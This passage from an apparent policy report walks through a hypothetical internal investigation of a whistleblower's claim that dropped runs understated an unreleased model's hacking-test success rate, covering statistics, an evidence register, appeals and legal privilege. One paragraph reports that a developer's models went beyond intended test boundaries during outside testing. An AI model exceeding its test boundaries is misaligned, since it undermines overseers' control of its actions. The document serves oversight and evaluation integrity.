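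The logs also show that the errors were not random. If they had been, about 5 of the 31 dropped runs would have been successes, and the chance of finding 19 or more successes would be less than one in a billion. An investigator who relied on the logs alone might accuse the test lead of hiding bad results. But the two-hour limit, which came up only in the interviews, explains the pattern without any dishonesty.

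The team then runs 250 new attempts with the same model version and a longer time limit. The model succeeds in 43, or 17.2%. If the true rate were 15.6%, anything from about 28 to 50 successes would be unsurprising. Because results can vary this much by chance, the committee should decide beforehand to show the new result beside the old one, not in place of it. Otherwise, a developer could repeat a test until it got a lucky score.

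Repeating a hacking test can be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended test boundaries. In the example, the developer runs the test on its own isolated network while the outside assessor watches, so the unreleased model doesn't have to be sent elsewhere.

### The evidence register and the reporter's comments (days 6 to 8)

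*Register of evidence.* The investigator lists everything the inquiry obtained, requested or set aside, with a reason for each decision. Part of the register in the example might look like this:

| Evidence | Used? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the 250 original runs | Yes | Copied directly from the server on day 0 |
| The 12 unfinished runs | Yes, as failures | The report also gives the rate without them |
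| The 250 new attempts | Yes | Same model version, longer time limit |
| Six earlier new attempts, with one success | No | Wrong model version loaded by mistake |
| The test lead's personal messages | Not requested | Work messages and the script's history answered the question |

The entry about the six attempts includes both their result and the reason for excluding them, so that the investigator doesn't repeat the test team's mistake. The team had explained why it dropped 31 runs but had not reported their results, so nobody could see that the exclusions mattered.

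The tester who made the report receives the draft and the register on day 6 and has two days to respond. A federal whistleblower gets 15 days under section 1213, but that is too long here. The test lead may comment on everything that concerns him.

In the example, the tester notices that four failed runs also lasted more than two hours but stayed in the score. This could mean that someone chose by hand which runs to drop. The investigator checks the script and finds that a second server handled those four runs and used an error code the script did not recognise. The rate stays the same because the four runs already counted as failures. The investigator still needed to check, and only someone who knew the servers would have thought to raise the question.

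### Decision, notice and appeal (day 9 onwards)

*Decision.* The committee decides the case, because the investigators have no authority over the release. It answers four questions separately:

- *Was the report correct?* Yes. All three runs had succeeded, and so had 16 others.
- *Does this change the result?* Yes. The rate is at least 15.6%, above the 10% limit.
- *Did anyone act deliberately?* The evidence does not support that. The team applied a bad rule.
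- *What happens next?* The release waits for stronger safeguards, and staff recheck every other test that used the rule.

Asking separately whether the score was wrong and whether anyone was dishonest prevents two common mistakes. A committee that finds no dishonesty may treat the complaint as unfounded, and one that finds a wrong score may look for someone to blame. If the committee rejects any of the investigators' findings, it should give the tester its reasons in writing.

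*Notice to the board.* The full board receives the decision the same day, because the quarterly briefings that California and Illinois require could come weeks after the release.

The developer might have no legal duty to tell a regulator, because a miscounted test is not one of the critical safety incidents that California's SB 53 requires companies to report. But if it had already published the 9.1% figure and left it online after learning the right one, it could hardly rely on SB 53's good-faith exception. A good internal rule would go further than the law and require the developer to notify the state attorney general and the EU's AI Office whenever a substantiated failure would have changed a release decision.

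The tester and the test lead each have ten working days to appeal to someone who took no part in the case, such as a director who is not on the committee and is advised by a different assessor. They can argue that someone had a conflict of interest, that the investigators missed evidence, or that the evidence does not support a finding. The NRC now holds a meeting at the start of each appeal, which is an easy way to clarify what is in dispute.

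When the committee has rejected a report and wants to go ahead with the release, the person hearing an appeal should decide within two days whether the hold continues. They should extend it only when the appeal points to specific evidence that could move the result across a threshold. Extending the hold for every appeal would let one employee block a release for weeks, but never extending it would mean that an appeal could succeed after the model was already public.

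### What the procedure costs

Executives will notice delay before any other drawback. In the example, the investigation finishes before the planned release date, so any delay comes from the score itself. A more complicated investigation could run past that date. The committee should have to renew a hold every five days and record why, so that a stalled inquiry can't block a release by default. Some employees might also file weak reports to slow a release they oppose. The urgency decision limits this, because the committee can't calculate anything from a vague claim that "the cyber tests are unreliable."

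An investigation can also expose a developer's secrets, but the developer can limit this risk. In the monitoring review that CNA describes, researchers from METR and Redwood were escorted and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. An investigator can accept such terms without losing independence. Investigating a dispute over dropped runs also requires little secret material, because the investigator needs the logs and the scoring code but not the model's weights or training methods. The logs still need protection because they record how the model broke into a network.

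Legal privilege is a harder problem. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company can keep confidential what its employees tell its lawyers to help them give it legal advice. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a court could still order the developer to produce the logs. But if lawyers run the whole investigation, the company may refuse to release the interview notes and the report to the tester, a regulator or the public. A developer facing a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI has a strong motive to withhold them. It also has a legitimate fear of sharing them with a regulator, because most American courts hold that doing so ends the privilege against everyone else.

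The company can reduce the conflict by keeping two files. The technical investigator writes a factual report that the company intends to share, and the lawyers write separate advice about liability. Witnesses may be more guarded if they know outsiders could read what they say. That drawback is acceptable when the question is about server errors, since the logs provide most of the evidence. If a witness may have committed a crime, the lawyers should handle that interview.

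The procedure can also harm the person accused. The test lead in the example followed his team's written rule but was under suspicion for nine days, and colleagues who saw investigators copying his files may remember that longer than the finding. The investigator should tell as few people as possible, and the board's summary should describe an honest error without naming him. Afterwards, the company should tell everyone who knew about the inquiry that he had followed the rule and that the rule was wrong. Punishing him would discourage other teams from reporting their own dropped runs.
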